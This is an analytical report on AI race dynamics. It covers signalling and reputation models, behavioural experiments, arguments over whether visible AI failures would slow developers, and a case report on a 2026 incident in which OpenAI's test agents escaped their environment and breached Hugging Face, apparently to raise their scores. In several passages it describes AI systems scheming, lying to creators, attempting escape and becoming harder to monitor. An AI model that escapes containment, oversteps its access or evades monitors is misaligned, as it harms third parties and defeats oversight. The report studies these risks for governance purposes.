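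Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are a poor way for a state to prove its restraint when it may soon gain overwhelming power. Restrained and aggressive states both want their rivals to stay calm, but an aggressive state gains more from this, so it will pay at least as much. Once it has that power, its earlier spending doesn't affect what it prefers to do. Instalment costs have the same weakness. A testing facility is likewise weak evidence of a developer's motives, though it may still make the developer's models safer.

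Promises and deposits change the later choice only if the penalty for breaking them is large enough. Suppose breaking a promise would raise a developer's chance of winning a $100 billion prize by 20 percentage points. The expected gain is $20 billion, so a deposit has to exceed $20 billion to deter it. If the prize grows fivefold, the deposit has to exceed $100 billion. Patell and Guest consider deposits one of the more promising signals but acknowledge that they have little precedent. Reputational penalties can also fail, because a sufficiently powerful state or company may stop caring what others think of it.

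### Cooperation among rivals

An opportunist may still behave well if it expects to deal with the same rivals again. Suppose several developers have agreed to limit their speed, and one of them can gain by breaking the agreement. If it does, the others stop cooperating, which costs it 2 in every later period. Its discount factor is 0.9, meaning that it values a payoff in the next period at 90% of the same payoff now. The future loss is then worth

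2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18.

The developer keeps the agreement when it would gain 10 by breaking it, but breaks it when it would gain 30. Observers who had seen it keep the agreement many times at 10 would be wrong to expect the same at 30, even though its motives never changed.

The discount factor also depends on how likely the game is to continue. The repeated race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which lets researchers check whether players' first moves predict their later ones, has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. This corresponds to a discount factor of 0.8. The future loss in the example is then worth only 8, so even a gain of 10 outweighs it. A belief that someone is about to win the race can therefore end restraint even if the immediate gain from racing hasn't grown.

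*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) applies this reasoning to companies that tacitly keep prices high. A company that slightly undercuts the others can take nearly the whole market, which is most profitable when demand is high. The punishment is the loss of future profits, which depends on average demand in later periods, not on demand today. A boom therefore increases the temptation to undercut without increasing the punishment.

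In their model, firms keep cooperating in a boom by lowering their prices just enough that cheating is no longer profitable. Developers might similarly settle for a weaker agreement. If a developer would gain 30 by breaking a six-month pause and 15 by breaking a three-month pause, but would later lose 18 for breaking either, only the shorter pause could survive. Restraint might therefore shrink as AGI gets closer, and observers could mistake the smaller agreement for proof that cooperation was holding up well.

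The evidence for the theory comes from industries very unlike AI. Rotemberg and Saloner find support in railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices. They concede in their working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), that other models can predict price wars in recessions, which was the usual view among specialists at the time.

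Downs and colleagues show how quickly a more demanding agreement becomes harder to enforce. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. To enforce a 5% cut, each has to threaten the other with two periods of higher tariffs. Even a threat to abandon cooperation forever can't enforce a cut of more than about 37%. A long record of keeping to the 5% cut would be no evidence that a 50% cut could last.

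Unlike the approach to AGI, a boom is temporary. If the stakes stay high, future cooperation also becomes more valuable. Suppose the developer loses 5 instead of 2 in each later period without cooperation, because an unrestrained race has become more dangerous. The future loss is then worth 45, and a gain of 30 no longer tempts it. Fudenberg and Koh examine a strategy of this kind, in which firms pace until one of them stops, and then they race forever. Restraint is hardest to sustain when the prize is large now and the winner will no longer need cooperation.

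### Reputation near the end of the game

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show how long an opportunist can hide its true preferences. In their model, a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, one in each market. It can fight a newcomer with a price war, which is unprofitable in that market but may deter the next competitor. A strong monopolist benefits from fighting and a weak one would rather give way, but competitors can't tell which kind they face.

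In one of their examples, competitors start out believing that the monopolist has a 10% chance of being strong, and a price war would cost a newcomer as much as peaceful entry would earn it. While five or more markets remain, even a weak monopolist would certainly fight, so competitors stay out. Competitors learn nothing from these markets, because nobody enters and both kinds of monopolist would fight if someone did. In the third market from the end, a weak monopolist fights only a third of the time. If the monopolist fights there, the probability that it is strong rises to 25%, and if it also fights in the next market, to 50%. A weak monopolist always gives way in the last market, so a monopolist that has never backed down still has a 50% chance of doing so there.

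For a frontier developer, the equivalent of fighting is paying for safety to keep the trust of customers, staff and regulators. An opportunist would do this for most of the race and stop when too little of the race remained for a good reputation to be useful. The model also supports taking lapses seriously. A strong monopolist never gives way, so Kreps and Wilson call a single retreat "conclusive proof" of weakness. Real developers make honest mistakes, so a single lapse is weaker evidence about them.

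The monopolist knows which market is last, whereas no developer knows exactly when the race will end. This uncertainty could keep an opportunist careful for longer. But a developer can see its own unreleased models, so it may realise that the end is near before outsiders do. Outsiders would then still rely on the developer's reputation after the developer had stopped needing it.

### What a calm period can build

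The case for trusting early conduct is stronger if it depends less on motives. Suppose two developers would each accept a delay of up to two months in a crisis. One has spent years building monitoring tools and training a safety team, and can investigate a dangerous model in six weeks. The other would need six months. The prepared developer pauses and investigates, while the unprepared one carries on. Kreps and Wilson make a related point about monopolists that expand their capacity before a competitor arrives. The extra capacity makes a price war possible but doesn't guarantee that the monopolist will want one.

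Habits and promises may also help. Engineers who have run the same safety test before every release will probably keep running it unless someone tells them to stop. A chief executive who announced in a calm year that the company would pause under certain conditions can more easily defend a pause to investors, who knew about the promise when they bought their shares. Promises are the least reliable of these, since developers have kept some of their written commitments and loosened others. A developer can't get rid of skilled staff and working tools as easily by making an announcement, although it can reassign both to capabilities work.

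Careless conduct in a calm period is also an imperfect predictor of conduct in a crisis. In the two-lab example with a 24% threshold for slowing down, a lab that put the probability of catastrophe at 2% would race, but it would slow down if new evidence raised its estimate to 30%. Its earlier racing would have reflected its low estimate of the risk, not indifference to disaster. This explanation is less convincing for a lab that was already warning of a 30% risk while it raced.

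Observers can learn most from a developer's decisions about sacrifices of different sizes. If it accepted a two-week delay and then a six-week one, but refused three months for a similar reduction in risk, its limit probably lies between six weeks and three months. Decisions made when a rival was close behind are better evidence than those made with a comfortable lead. Decisions that the developer had no reason to expect would become public are also better evidence, because an opportunist protecting its reputation has little reason to behave well in private. Observers should also ask who could reverse a decision and whether the developer has the staff and tools to carry out what it promises.

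Anthropic announced its six-week delay publicly, when its reputation for safety was valuable, so an opportunist might have done the same. A similar delay that became public only years later would be stronger evidence of commitment.

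## Experiments: how people behave as risk and reward rise

The models so far assume that players calculate their advantage correctly. Experiments test what real people do when researchers raise the danger or the reward. Only one of the paid experiments below imitates an AI race, and the others are games about climate change, bargaining and cooperation.

### A race with a private risk

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online participants, who each ran an imaginary company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid about 3p more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and players who tied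 split it.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. In one version, the chance of this was 60% for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round and 30% for one who had chosen it half the time. In other versions, the maximum chance was 10% or 90%. A player's choices endangered only that player's own earnings, and only if the player won or tied.

The table compares what participants did with what they could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

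| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Expected earnings if both always play Safe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | £1.18 | £1.22 |
| 60% | 56% | £1.18 | £0.54 |
| 90% | 56% | £1.18 | £0.14 |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They didn't, even though two players who were always reckless could expect to earn about four times as much at 60%. The researchers also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

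Temptation may explain some of this. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival always played Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, at a 10% risk of losing it. That move raised the player's expected earnings from £1.18 to £1.99.

Unsafe play was more common at 10% risk, but this comparison is weak. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing their first results, and its participants came from a different mix of countries (69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version). In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the level of risk made no statistically significant difference.

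Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rivals' moves. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an Unsafe move were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. This resembles conditional restraint, but each player's moves also influenced the other's, so the regressions can't separate cause from effect.

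First moves also predicted later ones, but weakly. Starting with Unsafe was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing it later, which would raise a 55% chance to about 62%. After the researchers adjusted for the rival's last move and the players' positions, the estimated increase in the odds fell to about a quarter and narrowly missed statistical significance. The prize and the maximum risk stayed the same throughout each race, so no participant went from low to high stakes during a race.

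The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. In the most detailed regression, participants who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just played Safe (p = 0.048). This result is no longer significant when the regression omits the first-round choice (p = 0.113). If the participant had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with participants who were further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

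Even if the effect is real, fear of losing may not be the cause. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could collect the extra 3p a round at no risk. A developer that had fallen behind in a race to AGI would still be exposed to a catastrophe that struck everyone.

### Dangers that the whole group shares

When a danger is shared, each person is tempted to leave caution to the others. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a well-known test of this, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) describes and partly repeats. Six players each received €40 and had ten rounds to collect €120 between them, so a fair share was €20. If they fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

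A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10%, €20 when it was 50%, and €4 when it was 90%. Success was therefore worth five times as much as failure at the highest risk, yet only about half of the groups at that risk succeeded. Most groups across all three risk levels failed. Paying nothing still made sense for anyone who expected the others to cover the shortfall or the group to fail anyway.

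Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups can do much better when they know exactly where the danger begins. They tested 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few, everyone suffered a large loss, the "catastrophe". Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

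| Chips needed | Loss for each player | Average number bought | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 avoided catastrophe |
| 150 | Unknown, €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 avoided catastrophe |
| Unknown, 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | Catastrophe certain in 9, 93% likely in 1 |
| Unknown, 100 to 200 | Unknown, €10 to €20 | 80 | Catastrophe certain in 7, 80% to 91% likely in 3 |

The difference comes from how much one player's chips reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each. The tenth player would save €6 by buying none but lose €15 in the catastrophe, so it is better to buy. Suppose instead that the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Once the group has 100 chips, another €1 chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and also pays the buyer €0.05. The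 buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the group gains €2.

Pledges also became less reliable when students didn't know the threshold. These students proposed higher targets than the others but bought about half as many chips. Roughly four in five bought fewer than they had pledged, compared with one in 50 of those who knew the threshold.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how uncertain a group could be about the threshold for catastrophe and still cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would fail once the range of possible thresholds was wider than about 16 chips. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups removed the danger completely and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the catastrophe. The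 share of students who kept their pledges fell from 80% to 55%.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be for its developers to lose control of it, so AI developers are in a position closer to that of the groups that failed. Evidence that AI is dangerous may do little to restrain developers unless it also shows how far they can safely go. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a climate threshold may come too late or leave too much uncertainty, and the same could be true of early signs of danger from AI.

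Unlike developers, the students in the chip games couldn't respond to a broken pledge, because they bought chips only once. Richer communication may also help developers. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, though this had no effect on committed free riders. The students did have one advantage, because the chip games offered no prize for finishing ahead of the others, and such a prize would have made restraint harder.

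### Larger sums of money

These experiments involved a few pounds or euros, and people might behave differently with more to lose. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 results on this question from 3,233 participants. In both games, one player proposes how to split money with another. The other player can reject the offer in the ultimatum game, which leaves both with nothing, but has no say in the dictator game.

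Raising the stakes had almost no effect on the share people offered in ultimatum games (0.02 standard deviations) and slightly reduced the share they offered in dictator games (0.14 standard deviations). The reduction in dictator games appeared to grow with the stakes, to about 0.2 standard deviations for a tenfold increase and 0.4 for a hundredfold one, though this trend is statistically uncertain. Larney and colleagues suggest that fear of rejection kept ultimatum offers up. If so, developers may keep the safety measures that customers or regulators can insist on and cut back on those that nobody can enforce.

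The players who receive offers change their behaviour much more. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, an experiment in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410), responders became less likely to reject the same percentage offer as the sum grew, and rejection rates approached zero. Rejecting a 10% offer costs the responder 2 rupees at the smallest sum and 2,000 at the largest.

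People would behave this way if they were willing to pay for a principle only up to a limit. Someone willing to give up 50 rupees to punish unfairness would reject a small unfair offer and accept a large one without having changed their values. The result gives less reason to expect customers or partners to punish a careless developer, because doing so would mean turning down more money as its products became more valuable.

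Other games give mixed results. Larney and colleagues cite one experiment in which higher stakes had no effect on cooperation in a group, and another in which people entrusted a smaller share of their money to a partner as the stakes rose.

### Winner-take-all contests and final rounds

A race to AGI might give most of the reward to one developer. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier tournament experiments, in which people often took more risk when more of the reward went to the winner, when they had little chance of winning, or when taking risks improved their ranking. The results also depended on the rules, the player's gender and whether the player had won or lost before. Few of these tournaments included a danger that built up with each risky move.

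Experiments on cooperation show more clearly how people behave as the end of a game approaches. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reports a new one. Pairs of players chose whether to cooperate in each of a known number of rounds, then started again with new partners.

In games of eight or ten rounds, players learned to cooperate until a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and then stop. As they gained experience, they cooperated more in the first round but stopped earlier, so looking only at the opening rounds would be misleading. In most versions of the game, there was almost no cooperation in the last round, or players soon reached that point. This fits the theory that a good reputation loses its value near the end of a game.

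Cooperation can decline slowly. Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer play and found that some cooperation could survive when the rewards for it were high enough. They also compared a shorter and a longer game in which cooperation was equally valuable, and players started out about equally cooperative in both. So longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because players can gain more by cooperating.

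First-round choices were a better guide in the AI race experiment, perhaps because its players, like developers, didn't know when the race would end. Players in the repeated games also learned from how earlier games ended when to stop cooperating, which developers can't do because they will reach AGI only once.

### Role-playing the race to AGI

Role-play exercises are much less controlled but include governments, secrecy and negotiation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep either decision secret.

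When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority internally. Races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, when time pressure usually prevented a satisfactory deal. Teams often broke the agreements they did reach, sometimes with cyberattacks or military force. One team, playing Microsoft, signed a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret. Players sometimes took strong safety measures early and turned to other goals later.

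The best results came when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over several in-game years and agreed on ways to verify compliance. Even then, a dice roll usually determined whether the most advanced AI was safe.

The players knew the subject better than most students would. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and four were for groups from AI companies. But people who have read about AI races may act out the story they expect, and the game encourages this because its designers set it up so that companies race ahead unless governments intervene. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had written records of only 17 sessions. The game is therefore better evidence of how an agreement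 might fail than of how often one would.

### From players to companies

None of these participants faced ruin. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would leave with a loss. Fear for one's life or company might make people far more cautious than the risk of losing €15 does. A prize of hundreds of billions of dollars might also tempt people who would forgo £2. The evidence on larger stakes can't settle this, because the typical high-stakes ultimatum game in the analysis by Larney and colleagues involved only $100.

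Companies also make decisions differently from people in experiments. A participant in the AI race experiment had two minutes to choose and answered to nobody, while a chief executive has months, expert staff and a board, which might prevent a rash decision or add to the pressure to win. The people who run frontier developers are unusual too, since anyone who strongly disliked racing would probably have avoided the job.

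That last difference may matter less than it seems. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict Unsafe moves in the AI race or contributions in the 2012 chip games, but the rival's last move and a known threshold were associated with large differences in behaviour. If circumstances affect behaviour this strongly, students may be a reasonable guide to how developers would react to a rival that speeds up or to a limit that everyone can see.

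These paid experiments are a poorer guide to what happens when the prize and a shared danger grow together, as they may when AGI is close, because none of them combined the two. The AI race experiment varied the danger but kept the prize at £2, and each player's risk affected only that player. The climate games had a shared danger but no prize for being first.

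## Arguments over whether visible AI failures would change developers' choices

The participants in those experiments knew the odds of disaster, but AI developers have to infer the danger partly from how their own systems behave. People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could change what developers or governments do. They disagree about whether such failures would make developers pay more for safety.

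### The optimistic argument

The case for expecting developers to respond has four steps:

1. Failures appear early and small. Developers replace their models often, and each model is much better at some tasks than others, so an AI that attempts something harmful will probably do it clumsily at first.
2. Developers see failures before anyone else, because they test models and use them internally before releasing them.
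3. Unsafe systems harm their owners. A company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files may lose the customer and face a lawsuit.
4. Developers therefore spend more on safety as evidence of danger builds up.

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* treats catching a scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developer, as a success. Redwood argues that once a developer has caught one, shutting down until there is a credible solution becomes "far more likely". *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, also from Redwood, more cautiously argues that a developer might knowingly keep deploying such a model, but would plausibly devote a much larger share of its resources to the problem.

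The claim that developers see failures first has some support. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, during AI development. The claim that unsafe systems harm their owners is more doubtful, since it applies better to failures like a deleted file than to a catastrophe that harms everyone.

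### Conditions for a warning shot to work

A failure can be serious and still change nobody's behaviour. Writers on AI governance have proposed several conditions that it would have to meet:

- It has to come in time. An AI that took control of a data centre would alarm almost everyone, but by then they might be unable to stop it.
- People have to notice it. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage but caused panic buying at petrol stations and drew in the White House.
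- It has to be sudden. Armed robots arrived on the battlefield in Ukraine step by step, from small drones to assaults without any infantry, and no single event made the world stop and reconsider.
- It has to be unexpected. A developer that predicted its next model would cheat on coding tests has no reason to change its plans when the model cheats.
- People have to understand that AI caused it. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. If AI had helped someone to start a pandemic, investigators might never find out.

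If a failure has a 70% chance of meeting each of the five conditions, and the conditions are independent, it has only a 17% chance of meeting them all. With five such failures, the chance that at least one meets all five conditions would be 60%. That estimate is too optimistic because each failure makes the next one less surprising.

For a visible failure to change what happens, people also need to have a response ready. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the American invasion of Iraq as an example. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and the September 11 attacks gave them an excuse, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A minor AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government already wanted one.

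### Getting used to failures

Yudkowsky and Soares recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Both have since happened in tests, and they describe the response as a collective shrug. The escape attempts were rare, took place in contrived laboratory scenarios and came from models too weak to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to find each slightly more competent attempt less newsworthy than the last, until one succeeds.

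Getting used to failures is partly reasonable. Suppose a developer thinks two possibilities are equally likely: a certain kind of failure never does serious harm, or it does serious harm one time in ten. After 20 failures without serious harm, the developer should lower its estimate for the second possibility from 50% to 11%. The mistake is to apply that estimate to a more capable model, which might do far more damage when it fails in the same way. NASA made a similar mistake before it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights that ended safely, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

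Developers may also have been indifferent only to harmless failures. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and reached real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Verma (2026) notes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that labs then quickly tightened security. Years of laboratory failures had evidently not made developers indifferent to failures that affected other companies.

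### Fixing the symptom

Even a developer that takes a failure seriously may not learn much from it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside the model. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of it leading to psychosis and suicide.

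Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse, and the crew could not open the hatch without first releasing the pressure inside. NASA changed the design, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. They also credit detailed crash investigations with keeping fatal airline accidents below one per 20 million flight hours.

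The contrast is fair for the model itself. Developers train a neural network instead of designing its parts, so they have no equivalent of the worn wire to look for. Retraining can make matters worse if it removes the visible behaviour but leaves the cause, because the developer then loses its warning sign.

However, NASA identified only the probable source of the spark, and much of its remedy was to make any fire less deadly, with less oxygen on the launch pad, fewer flammable materials and a hatch that opened quickly. Developers can similarly limit the damage from a model they don't understand, for example by restricting its internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI did this after an incident in its own testing, and paused its riskiest tests in the meantime. The comparison will fail later, because a capable AI might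 search for ways around a safety measure, which a fire doesn't do.

NASA also delayed its next crewed flight until October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire, even though it was racing the Soviet Union to the moon. The delay was less of a sacrifice because the Soviet Union had stopped its own crewed flights after a cosmonaut died in April 1967. NASA also had little choice, since it could hardly send up another crew in the same design, whereas an AI developer can usually keep selling a model that has misbehaved.

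Air travel also has stronger outside oversight than AI. In the United States, an independent agency investigates crashes, and the aviation regulator can ground aircraft. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A developer can therefore limit what AISI sees to avoid a finding that would be expensive to act on.

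### Opposite lessons from the same event

People may also agree about what happened and disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they should hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, they might say a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Both responses would speed up development.

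Such arguments are convenient for the companies but could still be correct, since a smarter model might be harder to trick. A developer can guard against its own bias by writing down beforehand which failures would make it stop. It will then find it harder to dismiss a failure as unimportant.

A failure can also suggest that AGI is close, which makes the prize look bigger. In the earlier two-lab example, the threshold for slowing down was a 24% probability of catastrophe. Suppose a lab starts with an estimate of 10%, then sees a failure that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Its estimate rises to 25%, which by itself would justify slowing down. But an AI agent that can break into other companies' systems is also an impressive product. If the failure convinces the lab that the prize is twice as large as it had thought, the threshold rises to 33%, and the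 lab keeps racing. A rival's failure might have a stronger effect of this kind, because it could also suggest that the rival is ahead.

When the danger is moderate, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do whatever they expect their rivals to do. A public failure could therefore make developers more cautious, because each would know that its rivals had seen it too and might expect them to hold back. A failure that a company kept secret could alarm its own leaders but would give them no reason to expect restraint from anyone else.

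### Whom the evidence has to persuade

Engineers, executives and governments probably respond to different kinds of evidence. The examples in the table are plausible guesses.

| Audience | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Logs from many runs in which a model tried to switch off its monitoring | One frightening conversation that nobody can reproduce |
| Executives | A failure that loses customers or leads to lawsuits | A failure that happens only in an artificial test |
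| Governments | Damage to the power grid, or an AI that can design new weapons | An escape attempt that the company stopped |

An engineer who catches a model copying itself to an outside server may regard this as proof that it is trying to escape, but an official who doesn't know the theory may think the company found and fixed a strange fault. This is a problem for the argument that visible failures would make developers more cautious, because catching an AI scheming mainly persuades engineers, while executives decide whether to shut it down. Governments are more impressed by evidence that AI can design weapons, but that evidence may make officials want their own country to build AI faster.

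Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, doubts that governments would respond well even to a disaster. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments didn't agree to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. He says only a handful of researchers wanted that work to continue, whereas enormous economic forces favour rapid AI development. If governments couldn't stop gain-of-function research, he sees little hope that they could stop rapid AI development.

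Readers who replied to Soares's post objected that COVID-19 is only one case. Governments acted forcefully after September 11, and prepared for the Y2K computer bug and for asteroid impacts before any disaster happened. A defender of Soares answered that AGI is a much harder problem than any of these. One reader also suggested that a warning shot might lead AI labs to slow down or focus more on safety without any new policy.

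The Y2K bug is a particularly weak precedent because it had a known date and fix, while the danger from AGI has no agreed date or fix. A company that ignored Y2K would mainly have damaged its own systems, whereas a developer that ignores the danger from AGI endangers everyone. The reader's point about labs is more promising, since a few executives can change their plans faster than governments can agree on a ban, although those executives also have the most to gain from continuing.

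### Whether danger will stay visible

People who would respond to a failure must first be able to see it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the "monitorability" of an AI system as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour and that recent incidents left extensive records.

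This may not last, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), developers' own reports agree with AISI's findings, and AISI sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. Monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. Some of the tests measured how well models could control their written reasoning when told to, so they don't show how often models would do so unprompted.

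Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that a superintelligent AI would give no warning, because it would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might not see its relevance to superintelligence. The usual reply is that there will be many systems between those two levels. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months might act before it is ready, and a model that is brilliant at programming might misjudge how people will react. These are reasons to expect some visible failures, but they don't guarantee that failures will continue until the danger is greatest.

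A fall in the number of incidents would then be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer's models attempt something harmful 100 times in a year and its monitors catch 90% of the attempts. The next year there are 300 attempts, but the monitors catch only 20%. The developer sees incidents fall from 90 to 60, while missed attempts rise from 10 to 240. If it took the fall as a sign of progress, it might cut its safety budget. To discover the mistake, it would have to pay for better monitoring when it appeared to need less.

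## Case report: what OpenAI gave up after its agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on these models left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to improve their scores. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

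OpenAI has published a good deal about what it stopped after the incident and when it started again, which makes the case unusually useful for studying willingness to pay. But almost all of this information comes from the company. Independent investigations by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, covered only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), a period that ended before OpenAI's response began.

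### From the first warnings to Astra's release

Most of the dates below come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using internet access that it was not supposed to have |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the cybersecurity tests, and on-call responders advised that the tests need not stop |
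| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and took the service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI found agents in its own network and connected them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly took responsibility |
| 7 August | OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have critical cyber capability |
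| 18 August | OpenAI described how it had slowed the scaling of its models |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had put on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI concluded that Astra did have critical cyber capability |
| 3 September | OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI lost about two days of cybersecurity tests because of the warnings before 19 July. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders were unwilling to give up more for safety, because on-call staff made the decision in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that agents were communicating with one another on a large scale.

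The incident weakens the claim that developers see failures before anyone else, which is one step of the optimistic argument about warning shots. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem since May, but Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

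### What OpenAI gave up

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described most of what the company had given up. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) explained what had restarted. Much of what OpenAI gave up involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| What OpenAI gave up | How much | What happened next |
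|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | A two-week pause | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold for several weeks | Restarted on 28 August |
| Research work in which models could run code or use the internet | Stopped immediately after the breach | Some resumed fairly quickly, but much of the work on Astra was still waiting on 18 August |
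| The research model behind the breach | All training and use stopped by 25 July | OpenAI encrypted the model and restricted access to it |
| Computing power for monitoring | About 20% of the inference computing power being monitored | A continuing cost |
| An earlier release of Astra | "A certain number of weeks" | Released on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to selected users |

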